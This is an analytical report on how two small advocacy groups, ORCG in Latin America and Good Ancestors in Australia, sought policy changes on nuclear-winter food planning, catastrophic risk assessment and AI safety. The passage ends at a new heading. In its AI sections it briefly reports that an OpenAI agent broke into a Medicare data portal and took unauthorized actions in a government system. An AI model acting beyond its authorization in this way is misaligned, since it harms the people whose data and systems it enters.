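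The step from 1,500 to 7,800 kilocalories matters most, because it would turn famine into plenty without new technology. The government would have to stop the breeding of animals for meat, have much of the existing herd slaughtered early, and shut down most biofuel production. Earlier climate modelling by Xia and colleagues similarly estimated that 1.2 million Argentines would starve in the worst case if farmers kept raising livestock and there was no trade, and that nobody would if half of the animal feed went to people. The two results are not independent, however, because ORCG and ALLFED took their crop-loss estimates from Xia's study.

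The estimates have also changed. In April 2023, ORCG estimated that Argentina could barely feed itself without adapting, and that redirecting crops would almost triple the food available. In the 2024 article, the country falls well short without adaptation, and redirection raises supply more than fivefold. The advice is the same in both, but such a large revision within about a year shows how much the results depend on the model's assumptions.

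According to both versions, exports could save almost 300 million people from famine. That number seems to include Argentines. With 14,000 kilocalories per inhabitant, a country of about 46 million people could feed roughly 307 million, about 260 million of them abroad.

### The eight measures

ORCG based its recommendations on a literature review and 11 interviews. Four of the five international experts it spoke to worked at ALLFED, so the proposals largely reflect one research group's view of the problem.

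| Measure | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Water | More wells, reservoirs and rainwater storage; campaigns to reduce use |
| Rationing | Legal powers to ration food and cut waste |
| Trade and support for farmers | Open trade, subsidies, and state purchases of harvests in advance at a guaranteed minimum price |
| Communication | One clear public plan, to prevent panic and hoarding |
| Redirection | Food now used for livestock and biofuel goes to people; dairy cows eat crop residues |
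| Farming | Cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and wheat, more cropland, simple greenhouses |
| Sea | More fishing and a revival of seaweed farming |
| Industry | Sugar from wood pulp and crop waste; protein from microbes fed on natural gas |

Some of the observatory's proposals are modest. One is to revive Argentina's seaweed industry, which harvested more than 30,000 wet tonnes a year in the 1960s and 1970s and now harvests almost none. This would pay off in normal times too, since foreign buyers are interested in several Patagonian species. Another is a legal framework for rationing, which costs little to draft.

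Other proposals are much larger. The greenhouse proposal would expand the covered area from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two years. The most ambitious scenario in the model nearly doubles cropland, from 37 million to 72 million hectares in three years, although only 43 million hectares are easy to cultivate. Most of the added land would therefore be pasture that needs more work and probably yields less. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for lower yields on such land in a related calculation.

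Fertilizer is a more serious weakness. Argentina used 5 million tonnes in 2020 and made only 2.3 million. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales proposed stronger trade links with Peru for phosphate, and with Brazil and the United States for nitrogen. But the United States would be unlikely to supply nitrogen if it were under nuclear attack. The 2024 article lists cooperation, trade and damage to industry among its uncertainties, and leaves the effects of industrial collapse to future research.

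Open trade would also create a political problem. If most of the world were starving, foreign buyers would pay very high prices for Argentine grain, and domestic prices would rise too. ORCG proposes that the state buy harvests early and keep food affordable for the poorest. That could work, but the government would have to ration bread at home while exporting wheat. It would also need the cooperation of provincial governments, which have their own constitutions and laws.

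### Did the chapter reach Argentina's disaster plan?

To decide whom to persuade, ORCG first identified 110 offices in Argentina's risk management system and chose ten as priorities, including the agricultural research institute and the military's emergency secretariat. It asked for a working group across departments to prepare a response plan.

Silvia La Ruffa, the executive secretary of the national risk management system, whom ORCG had interviewed, gave the official reply in a foreword dated June 2023. She confirmed that the national disaster plan did not cover an abrupt loss of sunlight. She endorsed none of the eight measures, but she invited ORCG to register as a civil society organization so that it could join the system's advisory council, and she hoped its recommendations would contribute to the plan for 2024–2030.

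ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes then became part of the working manual of the commission on information and risk scenarios. Torres and colleagues describe the chapter as an internal government document, so outsiders can't easily compare it with later official texts. The manual is still better evidence of influence than anything ORCG has shown for the EU's AI Act, because a senior official had put on record that the subject was missing from the plan, and a few months later a government commission was working with ORCG's text on it.

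Javier Milei became president in December 2023, replacing the government whose officials ORCG had been dealing with. The new government also reorganized disaster management. Hoy Día, an Argentine newspaper, reported that 12 structures in three ministries and the cabinet office dealt with emergencies, fires and disasters, and that a single agency would now coordinate them. The minister promised an efficient response "in real time", which is a different aim from preparing for a catastrophe that may never happen.

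In April 2026, more than two years after the previous plan's period had ended, the Ministry of Security approved a plan for 2025–2029 rather than 2024–2030. El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026) reported that floods account for 60% of recorded events. The official gazette, the Boletín Oficial, cites an older rule that makes the technical commissions the proper channel for updating such plans, so ORCG could still formally use that route.

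There is no confirmation that the Argentine government's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres* (2026) retains the chapter or any mention of an abrupt loss of sunlight. ORCG had cited its contribution to the earlier draft as an example of concrete impact before any plan was adopted. On the five-step scale, the proposal reached the step where officials understand it and came close to adoption.

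ORCG continued this work in 2024 with a tabletop exercise on feeding Argentina after a loss of sunlight. It also published a regional policy brief with ALLFED, *Resiliencia agrícola en América Latina* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues), which presented recommendations for other countries. ORCG (2024) said it was trying to get these recommendations into the plans of several South American governments, but named none that had agreed. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture has listed the Argentine report in its online library as *Food security in Argentina in the event of an abrupt reduction*, which makes it easier for agriculture officials to find.

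### New diseases and dangerous laboratories

In its 2023 report on Guatemala, ORCG proposed ways to prevent and detect emerging infectious diseases, which are new in people or spreading quickly to new places. ORCG based its scientific case on two studies from 2017. One identified the region as a hotspot, and the other found that the variety of wild-mammal viruses that could pass to humans was greatest along the Caribbean coast.

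These studies support watching the region closely, but they can't predict where the next pandemic will start. A country needs more than hospital reports to catch an animal virus early, since a vet or a park ranger may see the first signs. So in its later regional proposals, ORCG asks governments to connect disease surveillance across sectors and make it more transparent. It also asks them to protect natural ecosystems and monitor drug-resistant infections in farm animals.

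Guatemala does not seem to have responded officially. When ORCG listed its results in its theory of change, it cited Argentina's disaster plan and the EU's AI Act, but no decision by a Guatemalan ministry.

Also in 2023, ORCG mapped the laboratories in Latin America that handle dangerous microbes. The World Health Organization divides laboratories into four levels of biological safety, and ORCG counted those at the upper levels:

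- three at level 4, the highest;
- four at "level 3+", which have extra safeguards beyond level 3;
- 37 at level 3.

That makes 44 in total, although the count may be incomplete because countries collect the data in different ways. The number alone is a poor measure of the danger, because many level 3 laboratories do routine work on diseases such as tuberculosis, and the chance of a catastrophic leak depends on which microbes a laboratory keeps and what its staff do with them. ORCG made a stronger point about the lack of uniform rules, and it asked governments to tighten their rules and hold exercises for outbreaks that begin with an accident or an attack.

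In 2024 ORCG led a survey of professionals in nine Latin American countries about their needs in biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Respondents most wanted training and stronger regulation, and complained about a lack of money and government support. People usually ask for more money for their field more often than they ask for stricter rules. ORCG expected the results to become part of an international research agenda on biosafety. It did not report that any government had changed its laboratory rules in response.

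### Putting global catastrophes into national risk assessments

In January 2024 ORCG published its regional report on Brazil and the Spanish-speaking countries, which contains 19 proposals. The first is to include global catastrophic risks in national risk assessments. Many governments already use an all-hazards risk assessment, which ranks every kind of disaster by likelihood and harm on one scale. The United Kingdom's public risk register, which ORCG praised as one of the most thorough, includes several catastrophic risks.

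Such a comparison could change priorities. As a rough example, suppose that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that one in ten such wars causes the worst case, in which 1.2 million Argentines starve. The expected toll in Argentina would be 1,200 deaths a year. According to an estimate in ORCG's report, ordinary disasters killed about 4,500 people a year in Latin America and the Caribbean over a decade. On these numbers, nuclear winter would deserve a place in Argentina's assessment. But the "one in ten" is only a guess, and if the true figure were one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 12 deaths a year.

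Governments have understandable reasons to concentrate on familiar disasters. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1,534 disasters between 2000 and 2022, affecting 190 million people, and politicians get little credit for preparing for an event that may not happen during their term. ORCG answered that each dollar spent on prevention saves between $4 and $7 in disaster response. This figure is a good argument for flood defences, but it doesn't show that preparing for a nuclear winter would save money at the same rate.

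ORCG also asked governments to reconsider how they rank risks, create ways to finance preparation, and cooperate across borders. It wanted national plans to include specific measures for coping with reduced sunlight and to make sure food is shared fairly in a crisis. According to ORCG, no country had published guidance on the climate effects of a nuclear war, so a Latin American government that did so would have been the first.

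One reader welcomed the report online but asked why, given ORCG's broad definition of a global catastrophic risk, it concentrated on AI, biological risks and sunlight reduction and left out armed conflict and extreme global warming. By the reader's figures, the 1815 eruption of Tambora, ORCG's historical example of lost sunlight, killed no more than 250,000 people. The El Niño droughts of 1876–79 killed 30 to 50 million, some of them in Brazil.

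ORCG said it chose the three risks because scientists and politicians had generally neglected them, at least from the angles it took. Neglect doesn't show that these risks are worse than drought or war, and the argument fits AI poorly, since the same report describes AI initiatives by the UN, the EU, the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The argument is much stronger for food, because ORCG found almost no planning anywhere for a long loss of sunlight.

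The reader also noticed that much of the report was about local disasters and that it said little about Brazil and Mexico, which have more than half of the region's people. Another objection was that insurers would probably not survive a global catastrophe long enough to pay out. These comments identify a weakness in the report's evidence, since most of its statistics describe floods, storms and earthquakes. ORCG's executive summary says that the region is highly exposed, but one index the report cites ranks Latin America as the region with the third-lowest global catastrophic risk.

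The report reached a wider audience later in 2024, when ORCG issued a new edition with a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. The Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo* interviewed ORCG's director, Juan García, and Spain's *El País* published an opinion article by the group. This helped bring the subject to public attention, but no government is known to have added global catastrophic risks to its national assessment because of the report.

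### ORCG in 2025 and 2026

JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas (2024), in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, asked donors to support ORCG's work outside AI, which was short of money. On 30 April 2025 ORCG published an emergency appeal, warning that it might have to end this work altogether. It wanted at least $55,000 within a month and described three projects:

| Project | Cost |
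|---|---|
| Helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply an OECD framework for managing new critical risks | $60,000–250,000 |
| Persuading Brazil to add sunlight reduction to its risk register and prepare a response plan | $50,000–85,000 |
| A biosecurity training workshop in Mexico | $38,000–78,000 |

Together, the cheapest versions of all three projects would have cost $148,000, so the $55,000 target would have covered only one of the two smaller projects. The Brazilian project would have filled a gap in ORCG's earlier work. ORCG saw an opportunity in Brazil because the country was preparing a national risk management plan, as Argentina had been in 2023. The OECD project would have suited the group's small size, since officials in four countries would have applied a framework their governments already shared.

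It is unclear whether ORCG raised the money. Six people signed the appeal, including García and Guillem Bas, who led the AI policy work. In January 2026, Bas's Effective Altruism Forum profile still listed that position, and the appeal was still the newest post there. ORCG therefore seems to have been operating at the start of 2026, probably with AI as its main subject, but it is unclear whether it has remained active since.

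## What did Good Ancestors ask Australia to change in its disaster planning?

Good Ancestors asked Australia's federal government to produce a national risk assessment that includes global catastrophes. ORCG wanted Latin American governments to add these catastrophes to their existing assessments, but Australia didn't have one. Good Ancestors also asked the government to stop limiting disaster programmes to natural hazards and to write plans for specific catastrophes, including nuclear war. It made these requests mainly in written submissions, which Australian governments regularly invite from the public.

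### Two charities and an institute

The Institute for Effective Policy and the Good Ancestors Project sent separate submissions to the same parliamentary inquiry in 2022, so for a while both were active. But Astral Codex Ten, whose first grant produced the institute, treats them as one organization that changed its name and leadership.

The Good Ancestors Project aimed to find ideas that could help future generations and to support talented people in working on them, according to Giving What We Can. Another charity, Good Ancestors Policy, wrote the 2023 paper on crisis capabilities. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), a copy of charity-register data, shows that it had six volunteers and the equivalent of one full-time employee in 2023. CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026) lists the Project as a separate charity in the same Victorian suburb.

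The policy charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, had unusual experience for such a small organization. In his online profile, he describes about 15 years in Australia's national security community, including work in the Prime Minister's Department and as a senior adviser to the Home Affairs Minister. The group sent its longest submission to the Department of Home Affairs.

### The Disaster Ready Fund

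The Senate can refer a bill to a committee, which sets a deadline for written comments, publishes them and reports back. Departments also invite comments on discussion papers while preparing advice for ministers. Taking part takes very few resources, but neither committees nor departments have to act on the comments they receive. The Attorney-General's Department's *Published responses*, a page from a different consultation, warns that publishing a submission does not necessarily signal a commitment to act.

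Good Ancestors' first chance to influence Australia's disaster planning was a bill to convert the Emergency Response Fund into a Disaster Ready Fund, which could spend up to $200 million a year on resilience to natural disasters. According to the Parliament of Australia's website, the committee examining the bill gave the public one month to comment, until 7 October 2022, and reported on 16 November.

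The Good Ancestors Project argued in its submission that governments had historically neglected catastrophic disasters and that the bill should explicitly take them into account, according to its summary in *Disaster ready fund*. The Institute for Effective Policy sought an amendment to provide money for dealing with longer-term risks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*. The committee received only 20 submissions. The Parliament of Australia's list includes the two small groups alongside the Insurance Council of Australia, the Red Cross and the Australian Academy of Science.

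The bill became law that November as the *Emergency Response Fund Amendment (Disaster Ready Fund) Act 2022* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022). It still limited funding to natural hazards, as Good Ancestors acknowledged the following year. Those include rare catastrophes such as a huge volcanic eruption, but Good Ancestors found that no grant in the first round targeted a catastrophic hazard and that about half the money went specifically to bushfires.

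The Institute for Effective Policy reported one gain, telling Astral Codex Ten that the government had invited it to a national summit on risk resilience because of its work on long-term catastrophic risks. The invitation suggests that officials were willing to listen, but the institute is the only source for why they sent it.

### The Defence Strategic Review

The government was also reviewing its defence policy and asked for public comments. The Good Ancestors Project's *Defence strategic review* called for the military to understand and assess global catastrophic risks, which Defence could have done without buying anything. It listed nuclear war and nuclear winter, the effect of AI on nuclear risk, catastrophic climate change, engineered pathogens and threats from space.

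The Australian Government released the public version of its *Defence Strategic Review* in April 2023. Its best-known conclusion about disasters was that the armed forces should help civilians at home only as a last resort. The Australian Local Government Association reported that the federal government then agreed to work on local resilience to climate change without military support, except in the most extreme emergencies. That decision concerned who should help after a flood or fire and did not answer the request for a wider assessment.

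Some defence specialists shared Good Ancestors' complaint. Members of the Australian Security Leaders Climate Group, writing in Pearls and Irritations' *A profound failure to understand and accept strategic threats*, criticized the review for not being based on a national risk assessment. They added that the government had begun such an assessment in late 2022 but would have few results for another year or so. Their main concern was climate change, so their reason for wanting an assessment differed from Good Ancestors'.

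### The 2023 paper on crisis capabilities

In August 2023 the Department of Home Affairs published the *Alternative Commonwealth Capabilities for Crisis Response Discussion Paper*, on who could do more in disasters if soldiers did less. The public had until 20 September to reply. The department's summary mentioned COVID-19 and "a spectrum of hazards", which gave Good Ancestors reason to hope that officials would look beyond fires and floods.

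Good Ancestors argued that Australia prepares for the disasters its people remember, although most of the danger comes from rare, much larger ones. It had compared the risk registers that almost all Australian states and territories keep. The registers listed 31 risks between them, but only bushfire, earthquake, flood and storm appeared in every one. Good Ancestors found no systematic national assessment, whereas about 90% of the 35 countries in a 2016 survey, nearly all OECD members, had one.

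The paper made a good case against separating natural hazards from other hazards. Many of the same food measures would help after a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, but a programme confined to natural hazards can count only their benefit after an eruption. Better indoor air would protect people from both bushfire smoke and airborne diseases, so an official who considers one hazard at a time will undervalue it.

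Federalism makes the problem worse. State governments assume that the federal government will deal with national catastrophes, while the federal government repeats in its documents that the states have primary responsibility. Applicants to the Disaster Ready Fund must apply through a state, which prefers projects that mainly help its own residents. If Tasmania paid for a catastrophe plan that benefited all Australians equally, about 98% of the benefit would go to people outside Tasmania.

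Good Ancestors estimated how many Australians each hazard would kill in an average year, to show how poorly funding matched risk. It either multiplied the deaths in a typical event by the yearly chance of that event or averaged the historical toll.

| Hazard | Basis of the estimate | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | 206 deaths, 1970–2017 | 4.3 |
| Bushfires | 825 deaths, 1901–2011 | 7.5 |
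| Floods | 1,859 deaths, 1900–2015 | 16 |
| Heatwaves | 354 deaths, 2000–2018 | 20 |
| Famine after a huge eruption | 26,000 deaths once in 625 years | 42 |
| Pandemics | 19,000 deaths once a century, the average of COVID-19 and the 1918 flu | 190 |
| Nuclear war, high estimate | 16 million deaths, with a 1% chance each year | 156,000 |
| Nuclear war, lower estimate | About a 0.1% chance, allowing for Australia's remoteness | 7,000 |

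Good Ancestors called this "the crudest possible sketch". Nuclear war accounts for nearly all of the difference. The high estimate takes a study's figure of 5 billion deaths worldwide and assumes that Australians would die at the same rate as everyone else. But most of those deaths would be from starvation, and Australia exports food. ALLFED Australia, a research charity that wrote to the same consultation, aims to help the country feed its neighbours in such a crisis. The paper took its 1% chance from the bottom of a range in the United Kingdom's risk register and treated it as annual. If the range covers a longer period, the yearly chance is proportionally lower.

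The argument is weaker if nuclear war is excluded, but it still stands. Eruptions and pandemics together would kill an expected 232 Australians a year, almost five times the 48 expected from the first four hazards in the table. But the paper's figures don't support its claim that pandemics are at least ten times as deadly as all other natural disasters combined. By those figures, pandemics are only about twice as deadly once famine is included.

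The paper's case for planning depends less on these estimates. Good Ancestors put the cost of writing and rehearsing a plan at under $1 million a year, and noted that a single flood levee can cost over $100 million. If a food plan costing $1 million a year prevented a tenth of the deaths from a volcanic famine, it would save about four lives a year on average, at roughly $240,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of public safety. The tenth is an assumption, but even a much less effective plan could be worth the money.

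Good Ancestors made these main requests:

- a national risk assessment covering all hazards, which would guide spending, planning and the national stockpile;
- gradual reform of every plan, strategy and law confined to "natural hazards";
- a plan for each type of catastrophic disaster, including a civil plan for nuclear war, with regular exercises;
- a clear statement of which government is responsible for each type;
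- at least 20% of the Disaster Ready Fund for national catastrophic risks, and extra credit for state projects that help people elsewhere;
- tax-deductible donations for every charity whose work is relevant to disasters.

At the fund's original limit, 20% would have come to $40 million a year. The last request would have helped organizations like Good Ancestors, since donors could already claim a tax deduction for bushfire relief but not for work to prevent nuclear war. The paper also pointed out that the armed forces would be busy fighting or defending the country in a nuclear war, so they could not be the main source of help for civilians.

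### Catastrophes and car crashes

The paper used a figure from Andrew Leigh, an economist and the government minister responsible for charities. Leigh supposed, in a passage from his book that Good Ancestors (2023) quoted in an event notice, that humanity has a one in six chance of being wiped out in the coming century. If so, he wrote, a typical Australian is 15 times more likely to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash.

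The calculation has four steps:

1. One in six per century is about one in 600 per year. The figure matches an estimate by Toby Ord, who was counting irreversible collapse as well as extinction.
2. If everybody dies, each Australian's yearly risk is also one in 600. In a population of 26 million, that makes about 43,000 expected deaths a year.
3. Dividing one in 600 by 15 gives a one in 9,000 chance of dying on the road each year, or about 2,900 deaths.
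4. Australia actually had about 1,200 road deaths a year at the time, so on Leigh's own assumption the catastrophe would be about 36 times as likely to kill someone.

One in 9,000 is close to the American rate, so the comparison may originally have been about American roads. If this was a mistake, it made the claim too modest. The one-in-six estimate matters far more because nobody can check it against past extinctions.

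| Chance of extinction per century | Expected Australian deaths a year | Compared with Leigh's implied road risk | Compared with 1,200 road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 43,000 | 15 times | 36 times |
| 1 in 60 | 4,300 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 600 | 430 | 0.15 times | 0.36 times |

If the risk is ten times lower, the two sides of the comparison are roughly equal on Leigh's figures. Reasonable people can easily disagree by that much, since Good Ancestors' own two estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of 22. The comparison with familiar disasters is more robust. Cyclones, bushfires and floods kill about 28 Australians a year by the group's rough estimate, so even a one in 60 chance of extinction would mean about 150 times as many expected deaths.

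But the number is weak evidence for the requests. An emergency plan is no use after an event that kills everybody, and Leigh accepts that Australia has limited power to prevent one. "We're not the main player in any of these catastrophic risks," he says in Crosslight's *The future of humanity* (2025), although he thinks the country still matters. The estimates for pandemics and eruptions are better evidence, because plans and exercises help most in disasters that leave many survivors.

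The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. Good Ancestors' paper left out Leigh's "if" and changed "species-ending catastrophe" to "catastrophic disaster". Some of its supporters then told the government that the risk was "at least" 15 times that of a traffic accident.

### Letters from supporters

On the evening of 14 September 2023, six days before the deadline, Good Ancestors held an online session to help supporters "produce targeted submissions". The public notice linked to the group's draft response and particularly encouraged students at the Australian National University to contribute. The notice doesn't show who attended, but individual letters share so many sentences and arguments that their writers almost certainly worked from common material.

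In *Alternative Commonwealth Capabilities for Crisis Response Discussion*, Kerrison compared the danger of fires, floods and storms with that of falling off a ladder. Kerrison then asked for a national risk assessment, plans for all key catastrophes, and a federal government that starts with the largest risks while the states handle common ones, and acknowledged making these requests "along with others". Kerrison was more moderate than Good Ancestors, asking officials to consider where to spend the next dollar without turning existing programmes "inside out".

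Other writers added their own points. In *Alternative Commonwealth Capabilities for Crisis Response Discussion Paper*, Loughhead, writing as a Scout leader who teaches children what to do in a fire or flood, argued that communities can prepare for those disasters but need the federal government for anything much bigger. Cehic reworked the case around diminishing returns and suggested that the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) could become a world leader on the subject. Leong pointed out that the emergency management minister had called NEMA a "natural disaster management" agency, although its remit covers all hazards. Newstead also asked for a national risk assessment.

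Such letters are legitimate, and people who sign a shared argument usually believe it. The letters can show a minister that some voters care about a subject that seldom comes up in elections. But a consultation is not a vote, so an official who reads the same sentence about ladders several times learns no new facts from the repetition. The most useful parts were those the writers added themselves and checkable points such as NEMA's unclear role. Copying also spreads mistakes, as happened with Leigh's estimate.

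Good Ancestors values this kind of repetition. In its later funding appeal, it reports that officials said they had heard "similar" ideas from other sources, which it calls "echoes" of its public campaigning. If those sources include people who attended its workshops, the officials may be overestimating how many Australians reached the same view independently.

### The government's answer

The government published the submissions on 12 February 2024. The Department of Home Affairs' *Planning for the future of Australia’s disaster response* (2024) described the task as preparing for more frequent and severe natural disasters caused by climate change, and called the states and territories the lead in disasters. Good Ancestors had challenged both assumptions. Holmes's *Disaster management needs more forethought to avoid ‘polycrisis’, government hears* (2024) found overwhelming agreement among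 the submissions that Australia should plan ahead. Good Ancestors shared that view, but its priorities for planning were much less common.

Good Ancestors also told a Senate inquiry into disaster resilience that catastrophes would overwhelm volunteers and charities, and that the country needs more advanced capabilities, as summarized in the Good Ancestors Project's *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry into Australia's Disaster Resilience*. The committee made ten recommendations in August 2024. According to Open Forum's *Reviving resilience*, they largely concerned volunteers in the immediate response to disasters, along with funding, mental health and a register of national assets. *Government Responds to the Senate Committee on Australia's Disaster Resilience Report*, from the insurance brokers' association NIBA, reports that the government promised to look for ways to protect communities from more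 "catastrophic disasters" and rely less on the military. Although the group also uses the word "catastrophic", the government's reply was about disaster response in general.

The national risk assessment is harder to judge. The government had reportedly begun one before Good Ancestors wrote its 2023 paper, which said Australia had none. The group either didn't know about the work or didn't think it counted. Academics at the Australian National University had also been calling for an assessment, so the group could claim only part of the credit. It is unclear whether the government finished the assessment or included war and engineered diseases in it.

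The government did commission a narrower assessment of climate and security risks from its intelligence agency in 2022, and received the results, according to Climate Code Red (2026). That may have helped ministers think about climate change, but they can't use an assessment of one hazard to compare it with a pandemic or a nuclear war. The Strategist's *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent* still calls on the country to make catastrophic risk assessments a normal part of policy and to rehearse true worst cases.

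The one relevant success Good Ancestors claims is persuading the government to change a fund's rules so that its grants can address global catastrophic risks, but it does not name the fund. If it means the Disaster Ready Fund, the group got part of what it had asked for in 2022, and the change would count as adoption on the five-step scale. By 2025, when most of its effort was going into AI, the group had also worked with an Australian university to compare global catastrophic risks with traditional hazards. This was a small version of the assessment it wanted from the government, though no minister is obliged to use it.

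## What did Good Ancestors ask Australia to do about AI, and what did the government do?

Good Ancestors asked the Australian government to acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, set up an institute to test advanced models, and hold the companies that build those models responsible for the harm they cause. It made its first submission on the subject in 2023. The government announced an institute in November 2025. A year later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal, the government promised binding rules for frontier AI companies.

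### Getting the danger acknowledged

In 2023 Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, asked the public how Australia should reduce the risks of AI. Good Ancestors read the government's papers and worried that ministers might disregard existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit. According to Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI*, the group asked the government to do five things:

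- acknowledge that AI could pose catastrophic and existential risks;
- manage new dangers, such as "rogue AIs", as well as present ones, such as misinformation and biased algorithms;
- lead and join international efforts to deal with the full range of risks;
- build expertise at home, partly through an Australian laboratory that would assess models and build safe ones;
- create a legal system that holds people accountable for harm their AI causes.

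Acknowledging the danger would have required no spending, and it would have mattered because officials seldom plan for a danger that no government document mentions. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, similarly told the same consultation that the government's approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from frontier models.

Good Ancestors also worked through Australians for AI Safety, a coalition that argued in an open letter to Husic that Australia would get the economic benefits of advanced AI only if developers made it ethical. Greg Sadler spoke for the coalition on national radio. The group also ran workshops to help people write their own submissions, as it did on disaster planning the same year.

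Husic's next major paper, in September 2024, went much further. It acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weapons, and discussed loss of human control and accidents involving AI agents. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* praises its "substantial increase in maturity". The group had now got most of what it wanted from its first request. But in November 2023 Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognized that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, so ministers could hardly leave the subject out of their own paper.

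### Guardrails, hackers and consumers

The September 2024 paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Husic said when he opened the consultation (Australian Government, 2024) that Australians wanted stronger protections on AI and that the government had listened. The public had four weeks to reply, less than half the time allowed in 2023, and Good Ancestors had no time to coordinate a coalition response.

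Good Ancestors supported the general direction of the government's plan but not its design, which would apply one set of rules to every AI model and system and to everyone who developed or deployed one. The group argued that this would regulate some of them too heavily, others too lightly, or both. For example, a duty to look for foreseeable risks could make a real difference at a leading AI laboratory, but a shop that adds a chatbot to its website can't inspect the model behind it.

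Two more consultations began in October: a parliamentary inquiry into new cyber security laws and a Treasury review of consumer law. Good Ancestors warned in its *Cyber Security Legislative Package* that within the next term of government, unskilled attackers might deploy thousands of AI bots to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It cited research in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of "one-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that are public but that many users have not yet fixed.

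Good Ancestors' submission *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* argues that developers should bear the risks of their AI systems because the Australian businesses that use those systems often can't understand or control them. It adds that an AI accident could do far more damage than an ordinary faulty product, so AI should meet standards closer to those of aviation.

| Request in late 2024 | What the government did next |
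|---|---|
| Meaningful duties for frontier developers, instead of one set of rules for everybody | Left the guardrails out of its 2025 plan on AI safety; promised rules for frontier companies in November 2026 |
| Name "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires in the notes to the cyber security laws | Said its general crisis framework would guide the response to major AI incidents |
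| Count AI systems and models as critical infrastructure | Apparently did not; Good Ancestors made a similar request after the 2025 plan |
| Make developers bear the risks under consumer law | Found existing consumer protections strong; offered minor clarifications |
| Create an AI Safety Institute | Announced one in November 2025 |

The Treasury's answer did not address the main argument of the consumer law submission. Its review found that Australians have the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods, but Good Ancestors had argued that the same protections are not enough when an accident could be much worse and the seller can't prevent it. In July 2026 the government moved somewhat closer to the group's view when it included among its AI safety priorities a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm before it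 happens.

A Senate committee was also studying AI in 2024. Sadler testified in August, and Good Ancestors explained in its written submission how Australia could set up a safety institute that evaluates advanced systems, drives research and works with foreign counterparts. It also asked the government to use its biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a dangerous virus.

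The committee's final report, in November 2024, called for a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI. The law would also cover general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The finance workers' union had also wanted such a law, FST Media reported in *FSU backs Senate Committee's key AI enforcement recommendations*. McGrath and Reynolds, senators from the conservative opposition Coalition, disagreed in their *Dissenting report*. They accepted that governing AI was one of the century's great policy challenges but didn't want rules to restrict its opportunities.

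The government did not reply to the committee until April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), when it compared AI to electricity and the internet. Hunter Jay, director of a Sydney AI safety centre, complained that ministers were ignoring physical dangers and moving far too slowly. But he acknowledged in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the new safety institute might improve matters.

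### The 2025 election and the end of the guardrails

Australians for AI Safety campaigned before the federal election of May 2025, which the governing Labor Party won. Husic then lost his portfolio and his place in cabinet. The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives from having work ripped off* reports that he had been a leading advocate of an enforceable AI Act and had met resistance.

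Experts then wrote to the new ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, asking for a safety institute and an AI Act. The press release *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, published in Journal of Cyber Policy, presented both as ways to win public trust and speed up AI adoption. Good Ancestors had made a similar case to the Treasury in January in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, which estimated that AI could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030.

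Good Ancestors developed the argument in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which describes a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust" and credits the Tech Council of Australia for the economic estimate. The multiple seems to come from dividing the council's figure of $115 billion a year by its figure of $45 billion, which would make it a comparison of fast and slow AI adoption. Trust is only one reason businesses adopt a technology quickly, along with price, skills and usefulness, so a safety institute could not be expected to deliver the whole difference. A good institute might even reduce trust temporarily by finding previously unknown problems.

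The white paper also asked Australia to host an AI safety summit, write a more specific safety standard for advanced AI, and recruit leading Australian experts from overseas. For 2026 and beyond, it proposed a global treaty that could cap the capability of AI systems, which was the group's most ambitious request and the one Australia could do least to achieve alone.

In August 2025 the group published an "AI Legislation Stress Test", with input from 64 experts. For each of five threats, between 78% and 93% of the experts rated the government's measures inadequate. The figure was 80% for the threat of an AI agent taking unauthorized actions, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). People who agree to advise an AI safety charity probably worry about AI more than most experts do. Still, this threat was relevant, because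 an unauthorized agent entered a government system ten months later.

The press release came out while Labor was divided over AI rules. The government settled the matter in December with its National AI Plan. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, relies on existing laws and makes each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. It contains no mandatory guardrails. It expects AI to create "new and unknown threats" to national security but doesn't use the words "catastrophic" or "existential". The request for acknowledgement had seemed closest to success, but the government was now vaguer on it than in 2024.

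The ministers promised not to hesitate if Australia needed more regulation. But by August 2026 they had ruled out a single AI framework for the whole economy, according to lawyers at Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026).

### An institute that tests but does not enforce

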